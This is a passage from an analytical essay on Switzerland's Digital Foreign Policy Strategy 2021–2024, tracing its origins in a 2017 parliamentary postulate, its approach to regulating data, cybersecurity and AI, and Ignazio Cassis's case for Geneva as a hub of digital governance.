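# Ignazio Cassis and the Swiss Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021–2024

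## From a parliamentary request to a foreign policy priority, 2017–2020

The Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021–2024 is Switzerland's first strategy for foreign policy in the digital space, which includes the internet and other networks, the devices connected to them, and the people and organisations that use them. The Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, adopted the strategy on 4 November 2020. It covers four fields: digital governance, prosperity and sustainable development, cybersecurity, and digital self-determination. Digital governance means building rules, institutions and international cooperation for the digital space. Digital self-determination is the principle that people should be able to control and use their data and decide who has access to it.

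Ignazio Cassis headed the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) at the time. His department prepared the strategy, and he signed the foreword.

Cassis could not adopt the strategy on his own, because the seven federal councillors decide collectively, although each heads one department. According to the glossary of the Swiss Federal Council's *Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021–24* (2020), the entire Federal Council is responsible for foreign policy, while the FDFA coordinates it and keeps it consistent with the work of the other departments. Cassis therefore spoke for the whole government when he presented the strategy's positions, but any views he expressed beyond them were his own.

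Much of the strategy concerns International Geneva, the collective name for the UN bodies, other international organisations, state missions and NGOs in the city. In 2020 the Swiss Federal Council counted 38 international organisations, programmes and funds there, along with 750 NGOs and the missions of 179 states. Together they provided 45,000 jobs and more than 11 per cent of the canton's economic output, and Geneva hosted about 3,300 international conferences a year. Switzerland is their host state, meaning the country where international organisations or foreign missions have their seat.

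### Béglé's postulate

The strategy began as a reply to Claude Béglé, a Christian Democratic member of parliament from the canton of Vaud. On 28 September 2017 he submitted postulate 17.3789 in the National Council, the larger of parliament's two chambers, asking the government to examine how Switzerland could become the "global epicentre" of international governance in cyberspace.

He already thought Switzerland should work towards a Geneva convention on digitalisation, with principles for the peaceful use of cyberspace, and towards a neutral organisation to ensure that these principles were applied. He wanted the organisation to be modelled on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and, like it, to have its headquarters in Geneva.

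In his reasoning, printed in the *Ergänzung zu den Tagesordnungen* (2018), a supplement to the National Council's agenda, Béglé wrote that cyberattacks could cripple a country and that no state could protect itself against them alone. He feared that mistrust would set off an arms race and that states falling back on their sovereignty would break up the internet. He wanted states to report security gaps instead of exploiting them, and cited the WannaCry attack, which used a flaw that he said the US National Security Agency had known about and kept for its own purposes. He also wanted each state to answer for cyber activity from its territory and an international arbitration court to identify attackers. A UN expert group had made similar proposals in 2015, but Béglé thought they would not be put into practice unless state authorities took part.

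Others shared Béglé's idea of a convention. Digital Watch's *Preventing Cyber Conflicts* (2017) reports on a debate in Geneva that November about whether the world needed a cyber treaty. Jovan Kurbalija, head of the Geneva Internet Platform, a centre for information and discussion on digital policy, opened the debate by recalling that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention". Béglé's text mentioned the UN, the EU and NATO, but not Microsoft.

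With a postulate, parliament can only ask the government to examine a matter and report on it, whereas a motion can instruct the government to draft a law. Under the Swiss Parliament Act's *Art. 124* (2003), a postulate needs the approval of only one chamber. The Federal Council then fulfils it by stating its views in a separate report, in its annual report or in the dispatch that accompanies a bill. If the postulate is still pending after two years, the government must tell parliament every year what it has done about it. The government does not have to adopt what the postulate proposes.

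On 8 December 2017 the Federal Council recommended that the National Council accept the postulate, but it rejected Béglé's main idea, a "Geneva Digital Convention". It wrote that most stakeholders would be very sceptical of such a convention and that putting one into practice would be almost impossible. According to Ammann and Bieri (2024) in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, a University of Bern chronicle of Swiss politics, the government saw no prospect of an international consensus in the near future. It instead offered a report on Switzerland's priorities in international cybersecurity and digital governance.

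Mauro Tuena, another National Councillor, opposed the postulate, although it asked only for a report, and on 15 December 2017 the council put off the debate. The Nationalrat listed four of Béglé's requests for the spring session of 2018. Other members were contesting all four, although the Federal Council supported every one. On 15 March 2018 the council accepted postulate 17.3789 by 113 votes to 78, with no abstentions.

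The government now had to give parliament a report, but the law set no deadline. Parliament's evaluation service, the Parliamentary Control of the Administration (2019), found that the government deals with half of all motions and postulates within two years. Béglé's took two years and almost eight months from the vote, and in that time the government's interest in the subject grew beyond what he had asked about.

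### GESDA and the 2028 report

The Federal Council acted on Geneva's future well before it answered Béglé. On 20 February 2019, together with the canton and city of Geneva, it approved the creation of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that brings scientists and diplomats together to discuss future technologies. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council strengthens Switzerland's position as host state* (2019), the government wanted International Geneva to become the best place to discuss the issues that would dominate the global agenda in the coming decades, such as advances in genetics and the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on work. It also thought that international organisations needed a flexible instrument for reacting quickly to such developments.

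GESDA was to look ahead at digital, biotechnological and ecological change, analyse what it would mean for society and propose responses, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *FDFA appoints Matthias Egger to board of Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator* (2019). Cassis chose Matthias Egger, an epidemiologist, to represent the Confederation on the board. Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former chief executive of Nestlé, became president, with Patrick Aebischer, a former head of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology Lausanne, as his deputy.

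The sums were small. The FDFA contributed CHF 3 million over three years, the canton and the city planned to add CHF 300,000 each, and sponsors were to give more. On the same day, the Swiss Federal Council asked parliament for CHF 111.8 million for its whole host-state policy in 2020–23, less than the CHF 117.2 million for the previous four years. Operations were due to begin on 1 January 2020 (GESDA, 2019).

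Cassis had meanwhile started a broader project. In his preface to the AVIS28 Working Group's *Switzerland in the world 2028* (2019), he recalls that when he took over the FDFA, he found strategies for particular areas but no overall vision. Analysts told him that Swiss foreign policy was generally "opportunity-driven". In October 2018 he set up a working group to look ten years ahead. Its members were senior FDFA officials, the president of the conference of cantonal governments and outside experts, including the chairman of the engineering company ABB and a senior executive of the reinsurer Swiss Re. The group submitted its report on 2 July 2019. A closing note in the short version, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland in the world in 2028*, states that the group's conclusions should not be taken as the views of the FDFA or the Federal Council.

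The group advised Switzerland to stop treating technology merely as a tool and to make it a subject of foreign policy. It said the country should be a leading hub for governance and research in AI and other new technologies by 2028. The group considered Swiss research strong and noted that the country had many AI start-ups for its population. But it acknowledged that Switzerland had played little part in international debates on new technologies, and that the United States and China set the benchmarks in AI. In the group's chart of AI start-ups, Switzerland ranks fifteenth with 28, compared with 1,393 in the United States and 383 in China.

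The proposals ranged from the administrative to the very ambitious:

- Geneva should become the leading place for global debates on digitalisation and technology. The group saw the new GESDA foundation as a step in that direction.
- Scientists had suggested an AI organisation in Switzerland along the lines of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a counterweight to a technological arms race. The group passed the idea on and noted that a circle of like-minded countries would have to support it.
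- Switzerland could offer itself as a "safe harbour for data", with a kind of digital safe deposit box for international organisations and others. The group saw in this a possible new form of good offices, the traditional term for a third party's help in settling conflicts between states.
- The FDFA should create a unit of data specialists and diplomats for the subject. A tech ambassador, and staff with the relevant knowledge in missions such as San Francisco, could extend its reach.

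The AVIS28 Working Group was nearly as cautious about rules as the Federal Council had been in 2017. It treated new standards as a long-term goal and thought that, until states agreed on them, Switzerland should apply existing international law as widely as possible. It also saw promise in voluntary commitments on the use of AI algorithms. The group wanted the country to concentrate on three debates: security, including autonomous weapons; democracy and ethics, including privacy; and the social and economic effects of new technologies.

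Cassis called the report a useful basis for his department's work. In the preface he wrote that Switzerland, as a neutral country, was well placed to become a centre of digital governance, and that he wanted the group's work to contribute to the government's next foreign policy strategy.

### One of four priorities

The government approved that strategy within seven months, on 29 January 2020. It was the third foreign policy strategy prepared by the FDFA, which has had a mandate since 2011 to prepare one every four years. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out foreign policy priorities for 2020–23* (2020) lists four thematic priorities, which are peace and security, prosperity, sustainability and, for the first time, digitalisation.

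Swissinfo's *Swiss foreign policy prioritises digitalisation* reported that all seven departments and the 26 cantons helped draw up the strategy. At the press conference, Cassis named digital governance as a new topic for Geneva alongside humanitarian law. On the day it approved the strategy, the Federal Council also adopted its legislative programme for 2019–23, which for the first time included digitalisation in one of the three guiding principles for all government work.

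Under the new priority the government set five objectives, which the Swiss Federal Council reprinted later that year:

1. Switzerland will bring together all groups with a stake in the digital space to clarify their responsibilities and develop new models of governance. It will help to carry out the recommendations of a UN panel on digital cooperation, on which the former federal councillor Doris Leuthard had sat.
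2. It will work for a global data policy that promotes access to data and their use for social and economic development, while democratic self-determination, the rule of law and human rights remain secure. To this end it will set up an international network for digital self-determination. It will also use the opportunities of a common European data space, an arrangement of rules and technology through which several parties share data on agreed terms.
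3. It will promote Geneva as a hub for digital and technology policy. This means strengthening the Geneva Internet Platform, GESDA and the Geneva Dialogue, a forum on responsible behaviour in cyberspace, and working more closely with research institutes in other cantons.
4. It will raise its profile in digital diplomacy by supporting measures that build confidence between states and initiatives to clarify how international law applies in cyberspace.
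5. It will help developing countries to use new technologies and handle the risks. With partners such as the ICRC, it will develop a framework to protect humanitarian data.

The third objective retains Béglé's ambition for Geneva. Under the fourth, Switzerland would clarify existing law instead of pursuing the convention he proposed. The five objectives also reflect only some of the working group's ideas. They include neither a tech ambassador nor a research organisation like CERN, and they do not mention AI by name, although it is prominent in the group's chapter on technology.

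### How a reply became a strategy

The five objectives were only a few lines each and left much open, but the Swiss system provides for further documents to add detail. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) arranges foreign policy documents in three levels, which it calls a cascade. According to the department's *Coherent foreign policy in the digital space* (2020), the four-year Foreign Policy Strategy at the top sets the broad outline, and the follow-up strategies below it guide activity in each region or theme. The regional strategies include those for China, sub-Saharan Africa, and the Middle East and North Africa, while the strategy for international cooperation is thematic. The Federal Council approves the documents on both of these levels. At the third, operational level, the departments write guidelines and cooperation programmes, such as the Human Rights Guidelines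 2021–24.

By 2020, the government owed parliament a report on Béglé's postulate, and its new priority called for a more detailed plan on nearly the same subject. It announced the plan on 11 September 2020 in its domestic strategy, "Digital Switzerland", as a follow-up strategy that would explain what digital foreign policy was and define its fields of action. On 4 November it met both obligations with a single 48-page document.

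By its own account, the Swiss Federal Council went beyond the postulate in three ways. It took in recent international developments, above all the roadmap for digital cooperation that the UN Secretary-General had presented in June 2020. It considered the opportunities and risks of digitalisation as a whole, whereas Béglé had written mainly about cyberattacks. It also made the report a second-level follow-up strategy. This last step mattered most in practice, because an ordinary reply to a postulate can end with the government's opinion, while such a strategy guides the administration for years. This one ran until the end of 2024, a year longer than the Foreign Policy Strategy from which it derived.

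Béglé had left the National Council by then, but his postulate did not lapse. According to a Swiss Parliament fact sheet, a postulate can lapse on its author's departure only if the council has yet to decide on it, and the council had voted on this one in March 2018. Ammann and Bieri report that on 10 June 2021 the National Council agreed with the government that the strategy had fulfilled the postulate and wrote it off. Béglé had formally asked for an examination, which the government provided, although it again argued against the convention he had hoped for.

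## What the strategy says about rules, data and artificial intelligence

The strategy's main text is 17 pages long, and six annexes fill another 25. In it, the Swiss Federal Council describes five pressures in the world around Switzerland and then four fields in which the country should act.

The strategy identified five pressures: geopolitical and authoritarian trends, the technological race and concentration of power, the speed of digital advance, the importance of private actors, and legal uncertainty. It warned that rival blocs might disconnect their networks from one another, and noted that several governments were misusing digital technology to stay in power. A few countries and companies were accumulating data, making others dependent on them. Radio had taken 38 years to reach 50 million users and television 13, but the internet had taken only four. Large companies in the United States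 and Asia were setting their own standards through terms of use that affected billions of people, and politicians could barely keep up. International rules for the digital space remained incomplete, and states often disagreed about how older rules applied to it.

The four fields of action contain 17 topics between them:

- Digital governance takes in the approach to regulation, help for developing countries in building up expertise, International Geneva, and science diplomacy, which means using scientific knowledge and cooperation in foreign policy and using foreign policy to support science.
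- Prosperity and sustainable development deals with digital trade, data, financial technology and digital tools for aid. In the least developed countries only 19 per cent of people had internet access, against 87 per cent in developed ones.
- Cybersecurity covers the law on state behaviour online, confidence-building between states, cooperation with companies, and Swiss mediation.
- Digital self-determination covers people's control over their data, individual freedom online, a possible Swiss cloud and AI.

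AI comes last in the strategy, as the fourth topic of the fourth field. The Swiss Federal Council's press release on the strategy, *Promotion of International Geneva and digital self-determination* (2020), does not list AI among the focus areas in its opening paragraph. Most of the Swiss position on AI follows from the government's general approach to rules.

### Existing law first

The government called this approach moderate regulation. It described the approach in a single paragraph, which amounts to a procedure:

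1. Apply existing international law to the digital space wherever possible.
2. Check whether the existing rules leave a gap.
3. Support a new or supplementary rule only where they do.

Any new rule should also be technology-neutral, meaning that it governs what people, companies and states do rather than the technology they use. Under this principle, a rule against unlawful surveillance would be preferable to a ban on a particular kind of camera.

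The procedure is meant to keep states from regulating a matter unnecessarily or too heavily. It also protects existing law, which remains valid until states amend it. Switzerland has its own interest in this because it has little power to impose its will on other states, so it depends on international law. Its exporters also need legal certainty and fair competition.

In an annex to the strategy, the Swiss Federal Council sorts the rules relevant to the digital space into five levels. General international law, such as the UN Charter and the human rights treaties, is at the top. Below it are agreements on particular subjects, then laws of individual states or organisations that have effects abroad, then non-binding guidelines, and finally technical standards and best practices. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation belongs to the third level because it does not formally apply to Switzerland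 as a state but can matter there in practice.

Treaties on mutual legal assistance allow Swiss prosecutors to obtain evidence from abroad, including digital data. But if a company incorporated in one country stores the data in another, it is often unclear which location counts. A rule exists, so there is strictly no gap, but its requirements are unclear. The government wanted states to clarify such rules. It did not explain how to tell an unclear rule from a missing one, or who should decide, so the procedure leaves much to political judgement.

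States wrote most international law for themselves, but private companies run much of the digital infrastructure. The government wrote that a legal requirement is "simply empty words" if a technical standard makes it impossible to carry out.

The government favoured moderate regulation but supported additional rules for digital trade. Switzerland was taking part in talks on the subject among 82 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which together account for about 90 per cent of world trade. Existing WTO agreements already applied to digital trade, and the organisation's dispute bodies had issued binding rulings on it. But many questions about digital trade barriers remained open, which the government evidently saw as a gap.

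### The case against a single treaty

Béglé's postulate had pointed instead towards a single convention for the digital space. The government had called this almost impossible in 2017. In 2020 it added that states generally agreed that international law applies online, so the rules needed more precision and better coordination but no complete overhaul. Western states feared that a new treaty could undermine this principle, presumably because if states negotiated a special law for cyberspace, some of them could argue that the general law had never covered it.

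The government also objected that a binding agreement on cybersecurity was unlikely in the foreseeable future. Some countries wanted the state to direct the digital space centrally, while others favoured a decentralised model. The proposed Digital Geneva Convention had not won enough support from governments, researchers, business or civil society.

These are predictions about what others would accept, and they do not show that a convention would be undesirable. Only the argument from existing law does that, and it is strongest against a treaty that covers everything. It is much weaker against a treaty limited to a real gap, and moderate regulation would permit such a treaty.

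The government was also uneasy about the many separate processes that exist without a single treaty. It wrote that numerous ad hoc processes on new subjects such as AI had begun without coordination, that some were of doubtful legitimacy, and that their rules could contradict each other. Participants could then choose whichever process suited them best, a practice known as "forum shopping", and so fragment the rules further. In a footnote, the government cited a UN count of about 160 AI ethics policies in organisations and countries worldwide.

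The same number appears in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, which refers to over 160 sets of AI ethics and governance principles and no common platform to bring them together. The UN also found that developing countries were largely absent from the most prominent AI forums or poorly represented in them. The Swiss government similarly wanted processes to which as many countries as possible could contribute substantially, because it thought only these would produce lasting rules. That is a standard for judging a process, but it does not show how to reconcile 160 sets of principles. Switzerland was active in at least five separate forums on AI.

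In cybersecurity the government again preferred to clarify existing law. It put the worldwide damage from cyberattacks in 2018 at more than USD 45 billion, and thought that a small, competitive country could not cut itself off from the global network. It relied on eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour that a UN expert group produced in 2015, and wanted states to specify how international law applies alongside them. Switzerland had an expert on the UN group, which had 25 members, and chaired a larger working group, begun on Russia's initiative and open to all states. As chair, it tried to keep the larger group's work consistent with that of the smaller one. It also supported measures to prevent misunderstandings between states, such as exchanging information about cyber operations.

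### Free data flows and personal control

Switzerland wanted data traffic across borders to be "as unfettered as possible" for the sake of trade, research and development. It also wanted digital self-determination, which requires that people control their data, and the two aims can conflict. The government's idea of control included people seeing what data others hold about them and understanding what it is worth.

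The Swiss Federal Council placed Switzerland close to a European approach, which tries to use the economic potential of digitalisation while protecting individual rights as far as possible. It wanted to avoid two other models. In one, authoritarian governments use tools such as facial recognition to monitor people or control their behaviour. In the other, barely regulated companies can collect, analyse and sell personal data without restriction, and have little interest in informing users.

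The strategy relied mainly on trust to reconcile free data flows with personal control. A few actors held much of the high-quality data, which hampered innovation and competition. The government argued that people who could control their own data would have more confidence in a data economy, and that this would make trustworthy data spaces possible. These spaces should be decentralised so that no single company or state controls everything in them. Swiss researchers and companies would gain access to data they otherwise lacked, without individuals having to give up control. Common minimum standards would keep differences between national laws from becoming trade barriers.

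The argument holds only if people share more data when they have more control over it. The government offered no evidence that they do, and they could just as well use that control to share less.

In 2020 the data spaces were still a plan. The international network for digital self-determination promised in January and a second, domestic network would contribute to a report, due by the end of 2021, on whether reliable data spaces were feasible. The government left open who would run a data space and who would enforce its terms. It also acknowledged that it needed partners with a very similar understanding of democracy and the rule of law. This limits the idea considerably, since trade rules have to work between countries that do not share such values.

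The Swiss cloud was also at an early stage. Cloud computing gives users storage, processing power and software over a network, often from a large foreign provider. In April 2020 the Federal Council had commissioned a study of a possible cloud under Swiss legal principles, for use by citizens, companies, public institutions and the international organisations in the country. The main example was the ICRC, which holds highly confidential data about people in conflict zones. Such a cloud could make users less dependent on foreign providers and give them legal certainty about how their data is handled. A national cloud is compatible with open data traffic as long as its use is voluntary, and the government wrote that people and organisations could use it, without mentioning any obligation to do so.

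Switzerland could not set the terms for data alone. The European Commission had announced that it wanted to make market access for data and AI products conditional on a country having data protection rules equivalent to the EU's. Switzerland had more influence in the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. There it had promoted modernising a 1981 data protection convention, which had been the only binding international agreement on the subject for almost 40 years.

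### The passages on AI

The strategy's entry on AI is four sentences long. In it, the Swiss Federal Council acknowledged that AI offers significant opportunities for science, the economy and society, and named three risks: decisions that are opaque, that discriminate, or for which no human has final responsibility. It noted that many projects for international AI rules were under way, and promised to support moderate regulation that promotes the use of AI but counteracts specific risks. For military AI, Switzerland would uphold existing international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of hostilities and protects the victims of armed conflicts.

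All three risks arise when a system makes or prepares decisions about people. The United Nations, for example, had warned in its roadmap that surveillance technologies could reinforce social biases and so prevent members of minorities from getting loans. The Swiss entry contains no examples, and the government did not explain which existing laws dealt with these risks or where it saw gaps.

The strategy's glossary defines AI as "a technology that combines data, algorithms and computing power". This definition is broad enough to include an ordinary payroll program. The vagueness does little harm in a foreign policy paper, which creates no legal duties, but a law that used this definition would have no clear scope.

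In the strategy, the government also saw signs of a technological race, particularly in AI, citing the 2028 working group. In an annex, it noted that robotics, AI and connected devices would partly replace human work and could raise unemployment. Cassis wrote in the foreword that AI was "opening up a whole new world of possibilities". In an article on the day of adoption, his department, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, warned that people could abuse AI to cause serious harm and that this danger "is often underestimated". The strategy itself contains no equally direct warning about AI.

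The annexes also show where Switzerland was already working on the subject:

| Forum | Work on AI in 2020 | Switzerland's part |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | A committee was studying whether a legal framework for AI, based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, was feasible | Member of the committee |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | An expert group was discussing lethal autonomous weapons and could make recommendations in 2021 | Author of a working paper on humanitarian law |
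| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Its members had adopted five principles for responsible AI and five recommendations to governments in 2019 | Member of the expert group that drafted them |
| UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation | A working group was preparing a recommendation on AI ethics for 2021 | Participant in the consultations |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | The ITU had held a yearly summit on AI for sustainable development since 2017 | Partner of the summit since 2019 |

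The government listed the Council of Europe committee and the weapons talks among the most important processes for developing international rules. Both were considering whether new law was needed, which is the second step of moderate regulation.

### The procedure applied to military AI

Military AI is the only use of AI for which the strategy specifies which existing law applies. The procedure can be traced to its end through later Swiss statements.

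Humanitarian law prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, and it makes no exception for AI. The expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that this law applies fully to all weapons systems, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*. The Swiss FDFA also treats compliance with humanitarian law as the starting point for evaluating such weapons in *Conventional weapons*, its page on arms control policy. A weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires is therefore unlawful even without a new treaty.

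Existing law is less clear about human control. Commanders must ensure that they use a weapon lawfully, but states have not agreed on how much control, or what kind, commanders need over a system that selects its own targets. The Swiss FDFA thinks this question particularly needs clarifying. In the 2020 strategy, the government noted only that the weapons talks were examining the need for regulation, and did not yet say that new rules were necessary.

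By May 2024 Switzerland had reached that conclusion. In the FDFA's *Views of Switzerland on “lethal autonomous weapons systems”* (2024), a submission to the UN, it supported negotiating an international instrument with two tiers. The first would prohibit systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, for instance because they are too unpredictable or because nobody can sufficiently restrict the extent and timing of the force they use. The second would regulate systems that can comply, requiring human control and limiting both the weapons and the situations in which armed forces deploy them.

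The proposal largely respects the principle of technological neutrality. Switzerland defined autonomous weapons by their function, regardless of software type, as weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without direct human intervention once activated. But the first tier would ban certain systems outright, so the distinction between regulating conduct and regulating technology is not sharp.

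New rules also require the agreement of other states. The ICRC called the expert group's draft report a strong and sufficient basis for a binding instrument and urged states to begin negotiations. The November 2026 talks still ended without a firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries would continue talking until 2028. Switzerland had applied the existing law, identified a gap and backed a rule to fill it, but moderate regulation gives it no means of bypassing a state that refuses to negotiate.

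### Risks missing from the strategy

The strategy's 48 pages, including a 15-page annex on organisations and forums, do not discuss whether people could lose control of highly capable AI systems, or whether AI could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons. The Swiss Federal Council expected digital technology and biotechnology to amplify each other's potential for change, but did not warn of either risk. The chapter on cybersecurity covers disinformation and attacks on infrastructure, but not the use of AI for either. The strategy comes closest to these risks in the annex's entry on the UN's disarmament research institute, which was studying machine learning and AI as means of warfare.

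The strategy also omits deepfakes, although the United Nations had named them in the roadmap that the Swiss government cited repeatedly. It does not discuss how developers should test AI systems before use or what should happen when a system fails.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence for the Confederation* (2021), a domestic paper that drew on the strategy, required AI systems to be safe, robust and resilient, and called for safeguards against serious misuse. It also turned the strategy's concern about human responsibility into a firm principle that nobody should be able to delegate responsibility to machines. The guidelines apply to federal agencies, including when they help to shape international rules on AI, so Swiss negotiators had more guidance than the four sentences in the strategy.

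## The plan for Geneva, Cassis's case for it and the critics' answer

The government gave AI four sentences in the strategy, but it gave Geneva a topic of its own and most of a chapter. The Swiss Federal Council wanted the city to be "a leading centre for debate on digitalisation and technology", and it planned to:

- attract to Geneva "institutional pillars" of any future system of digital governance
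- strengthen institutions already there, such as the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss internet policy
- give the Geneva Internet Platform a stronger role in carrying out the UN Secretary-General's roadmap for digital cooperation
- see that international organisations based in Switzerland store their data safely in the country.

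The government did not name the institutions it hoped to attract. It came closest in a short list of "specific ideas for the future" linked to the UN roadmap, each described in only a phrase. The list includes the special envoy on technology whom the Secretary-General planned to appoint, an international AI centre, digital helpdesks, and talks with investors about extending internet access to around 40 per cent of the world's population. The list appears in the chapter on Switzerland's opportunities as a hub, but the government did not say outright that the envoy should work from Geneva. It also did not say what the AI centre would do, who would belong to it or who would pay, so the centre could have been a research laboratory like the one the 2028 working group had relayed as an idea, or a small policy office.

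The proposal on data was more concrete. The government said openly that safe storage would give Switzerland a "practical competitive edge" over other possible host states. The protection of confidential data on Swiss servers also depends on the law, and Switzerland was working on that too. In November 2020 it added a protocol to its headquarters agreement with the ICRC that deals explicitly with digital matters, as Swissinfo (2020) reported. Both sides wanted to protect the ICRC's sensitive data better.

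### Why Geneva

The Swiss Federal Council's case rested partly on trust in Switzerland as a mediator. It argued that rival blocs were forming in the digital space and that the world needed mediators. Switzerland was neutral, belonged to neither the EU nor NATO, and had long experience of good offices. As evidence, the Council cited the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003, and the reform of ICANN, the organisation that assigns internet addresses. The US government supervised ICANN directly until 2016, which caused two decades of political controversy. Switzerland chaired ICANN's committee of governments during the negotiations that ended US supervision.

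These examples show that other states accept Switzerland as chair. They are weaker evidence that states will move institutions to Geneva, because chairing requires only a capable diplomat, while other cities also want the jobs and influence that an institution brings.

Jon Fanzun, the FDFA's special envoy for cyber foreign and security policy, gave a more practical example in the department's *Issues of digital governance affect us all* (2020). Fifteen companies were taking part in the Geneva Dialogue, including Microsoft, the Chinese company Huawei and the Russian company Kaspersky. They had identified good practices for making products secure and planned to draw up minimum requirements together. Fanzun called the dialogue a concrete implementation of the new strategy, although the FDFA had launched the dialogue two years before the government adopted the strategy.

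The other argument was that much of the necessary expertise was already in the city. The ITU, two large standards organisations, the World Economic Forum and the IGF secretariat were all based in or near Geneva. Digitalisation was also changing the work of established Geneva organisations such as the WTO, the UN Human Rights Council and the ICRC. The government expected this expertise to attract more, and cited the recent arrival of the Libra Association, which was planning a digital currency, and the CyberPeace Institute.

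The Swiss Federal Council overstated the history a little when it credited CERN with a major role in starting the development of the internet. CERN's contribution was the World Wide Web, which runs on top of the internet. The internet's basic protocols came from the United States, which matters for the critics' case below.

### Cassis before the strategy

Cassis had been making the case for eighteen months when the government adopted the strategy. In May 2019 he told an audience at the University of St. Gallen that anyone who wants to break new ground has to "understand science as well as diplomacy", according to the FDFA's *Federal Council appoints special representative for science diplomacy* (2021). He was probably speaking at the university's annual celebration on 25 May, since its *Dies academicus 2019 with Federal Council Ignazio Cassis* (2019) lists him among the guests.

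That November he spoke at the IGF's meeting in Berlin. According to the FDFA's *Internet Governance Forum* (2019), he said the current institutional framework was "no longer adequate". He praised the forum as a place to identify new issues but wanted its discussions to lead to political decisions and tangible results. He therefore said that everyone with a stake should work on solutions together, which he called a "typically Swiss approach".

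In Switzerland, a long consultation usually ends with a vote in parliament or a popular vote, and the losing side accepts the result. International digital policy has no such vote, so the comparison is limited, and Cassis did not explain who would make the decisions after everyone had spoken. In the press release, the department also warns that AI "threatens to outstrip human intelligence", but it does not attribute those words to Cassis.

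In Davos two months later, he called Geneva a "laboratory for addressing digital governance issues". Cassis (2020) said in *Geneva Day* that new technologies needed "equally innovative approaches to governance", and that the UN had to listen to new voices and create effective new instruments to stay relevant. At this stage he argued mainly for new institutions and ways of working, and said little about law.

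His foreword to the strategy is more reserved. Cassis asked how Switzerland could strengthen Geneva as a hub for digital governance, and left the answer to the chapters that followed. In the foreword's only sentence on AI, he contrasted the "whole new world of possibilities" with the routine tasks that computers had long done. He mentioned cyberattacks, crime, political manipulation and growing dependencies as dangers of digitalisation in general. On its website, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs attributed to the foreword a sentence about AI becoming part of everyday life, but the published English text does not contain it.

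### "International capital of digital governance"

Cassis was much bolder in an interview at the Swiss Digital Days, an annual public event on digitalisation. His department, the FDFA, published an account of the interview, *Geneva is to become the international capital of digital governance* (2020), on the day the strategy was adopted.

Cassis reasoned that the digital space has no national borders and therefore needs global rules. International organisations, many of them in Geneva, help to make such rules. He said that more than half of international talks on governance already took place there, so Switzerland should use this know-how to make the city the "international capital of digital governance as well".

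The argument depends heavily on this figure, but Cassis gave no source for it and did not explain what counts as a talk. The figure also covers governance in general, so Geneva could host most of the world's meetings on health, trade and refugees and still have a modest share of those on the internet. And people may make decisions somewhere other than where they hold these meetings.

"Capital" was also a larger claim than the government had made. There is normally only one capital, and people expect decisions to be made there, whereas several cities can be leading centres for debate. The Swiss Federal Council called International Geneva "the epicentre of international governance" in the strategy's conclusion, but it meant governance as a whole and used the word "hub" for the digital field.

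In the department's English text, Cassis says, "We must not develop a new law, but adapt the existing one". Taken literally, this is stricter than moderate regulation, which allows new rules where existing ones leave a gap. But the sentence reads like a translation, and the German "nicht müssen" means "need not", so he may only have meant that the digital space does not need a separate body of law. He also left open what adapting the law involves. States can reinterpret an old treaty fairly quietly, but to amend it they have to negotiate, which brings many of the same difficulties as negotiating a new treaty.

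One of Cassis's remarks has no counterpart in the strategy. After noting that many organisations in Geneva dealt with digitalisation in different ways, he said, "Now we need a directorate to structure this work". He could have meant an international office or a unit in his own department, which created a Digitalisation Division the following year. An international office would have been a significant proposal, but he said nothing about its powers or members. He did not mention AI in the published interview.

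### After the strategy

Seven weeks later Cassis answered written questions from the news outlet Geneva Solutions. In GESDA's *Ignazio Cassis*, published on 23 December 2020, he called Geneva the "ideal hub" for promoting shared rules. He cited Switzerland's neutrality, good offices, technical universities and technology companies, much as the government had in the strategy.

The interviewer also asked whether Geneva could survive high living costs, remote working and competition from other cities. Cassis replied that the city brings together many public and private bodies within ten square kilometres, which makes cooperation more efficient and indirectly reduces its cost. That may well be true, but he offered no figures, and the argument is stronger for organisations already in Geneva than for those deciding where to go. Asked if Switzerland wanted a second CERN, he said that "GESDA is not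 CERN" and that the two had different tasks.

He said more about AI in 2021, but always discussed it as one technology among several. In *More science in diplomacy, more diplomacy in science*, delivered in Lugano that May, Cassis (2021) named advanced AI alongside quantum technology, human augmentation and "robot warriors", and said that "the potential is enormous; so too the risks". He wanted the international community to bring such tools into line with international legal norms early, and saw GESDA as the place where scientists, governments and technology companies could prepare for this.

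In Lucerne in November, Cassis (2021) said in *Blick in die Zukunft* that people certainly did not understand all the consequences of AI and similar developments. By then GESDA had published its first "radar", in which 543 scientists described the advances they expected within five, ten and twenty-five years. Cassis illustrated its purpose with the mRNA technology behind the Covid-19 vaccines. Researchers had known of it for about thirty years, and he wondered whether the early phase of the pandemic would have gone differently if governments had considered its uses in advance.

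The Lucerne speech also contains Cassis's plainest account of why Geneva matters to Switzerland. He cited the country's dependence on international rules and its standing abroad. All states are formally equal, he argued, but they listen more readily to a state they respect, and Switzerland owes part of that respect to International Geneva. He admitted that GESDA's method was new and untested. He also said the foundation would not carry out solutions itself, because that was up to states and existing organisations.

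### First reactions

The broadcaster Swissinfo mostly relayed the government's aims in its initial report, *Switzerland outlines digital foreign policy strategy*. In a longer article in December 2020, it asked two outsiders what such strategies were good for.

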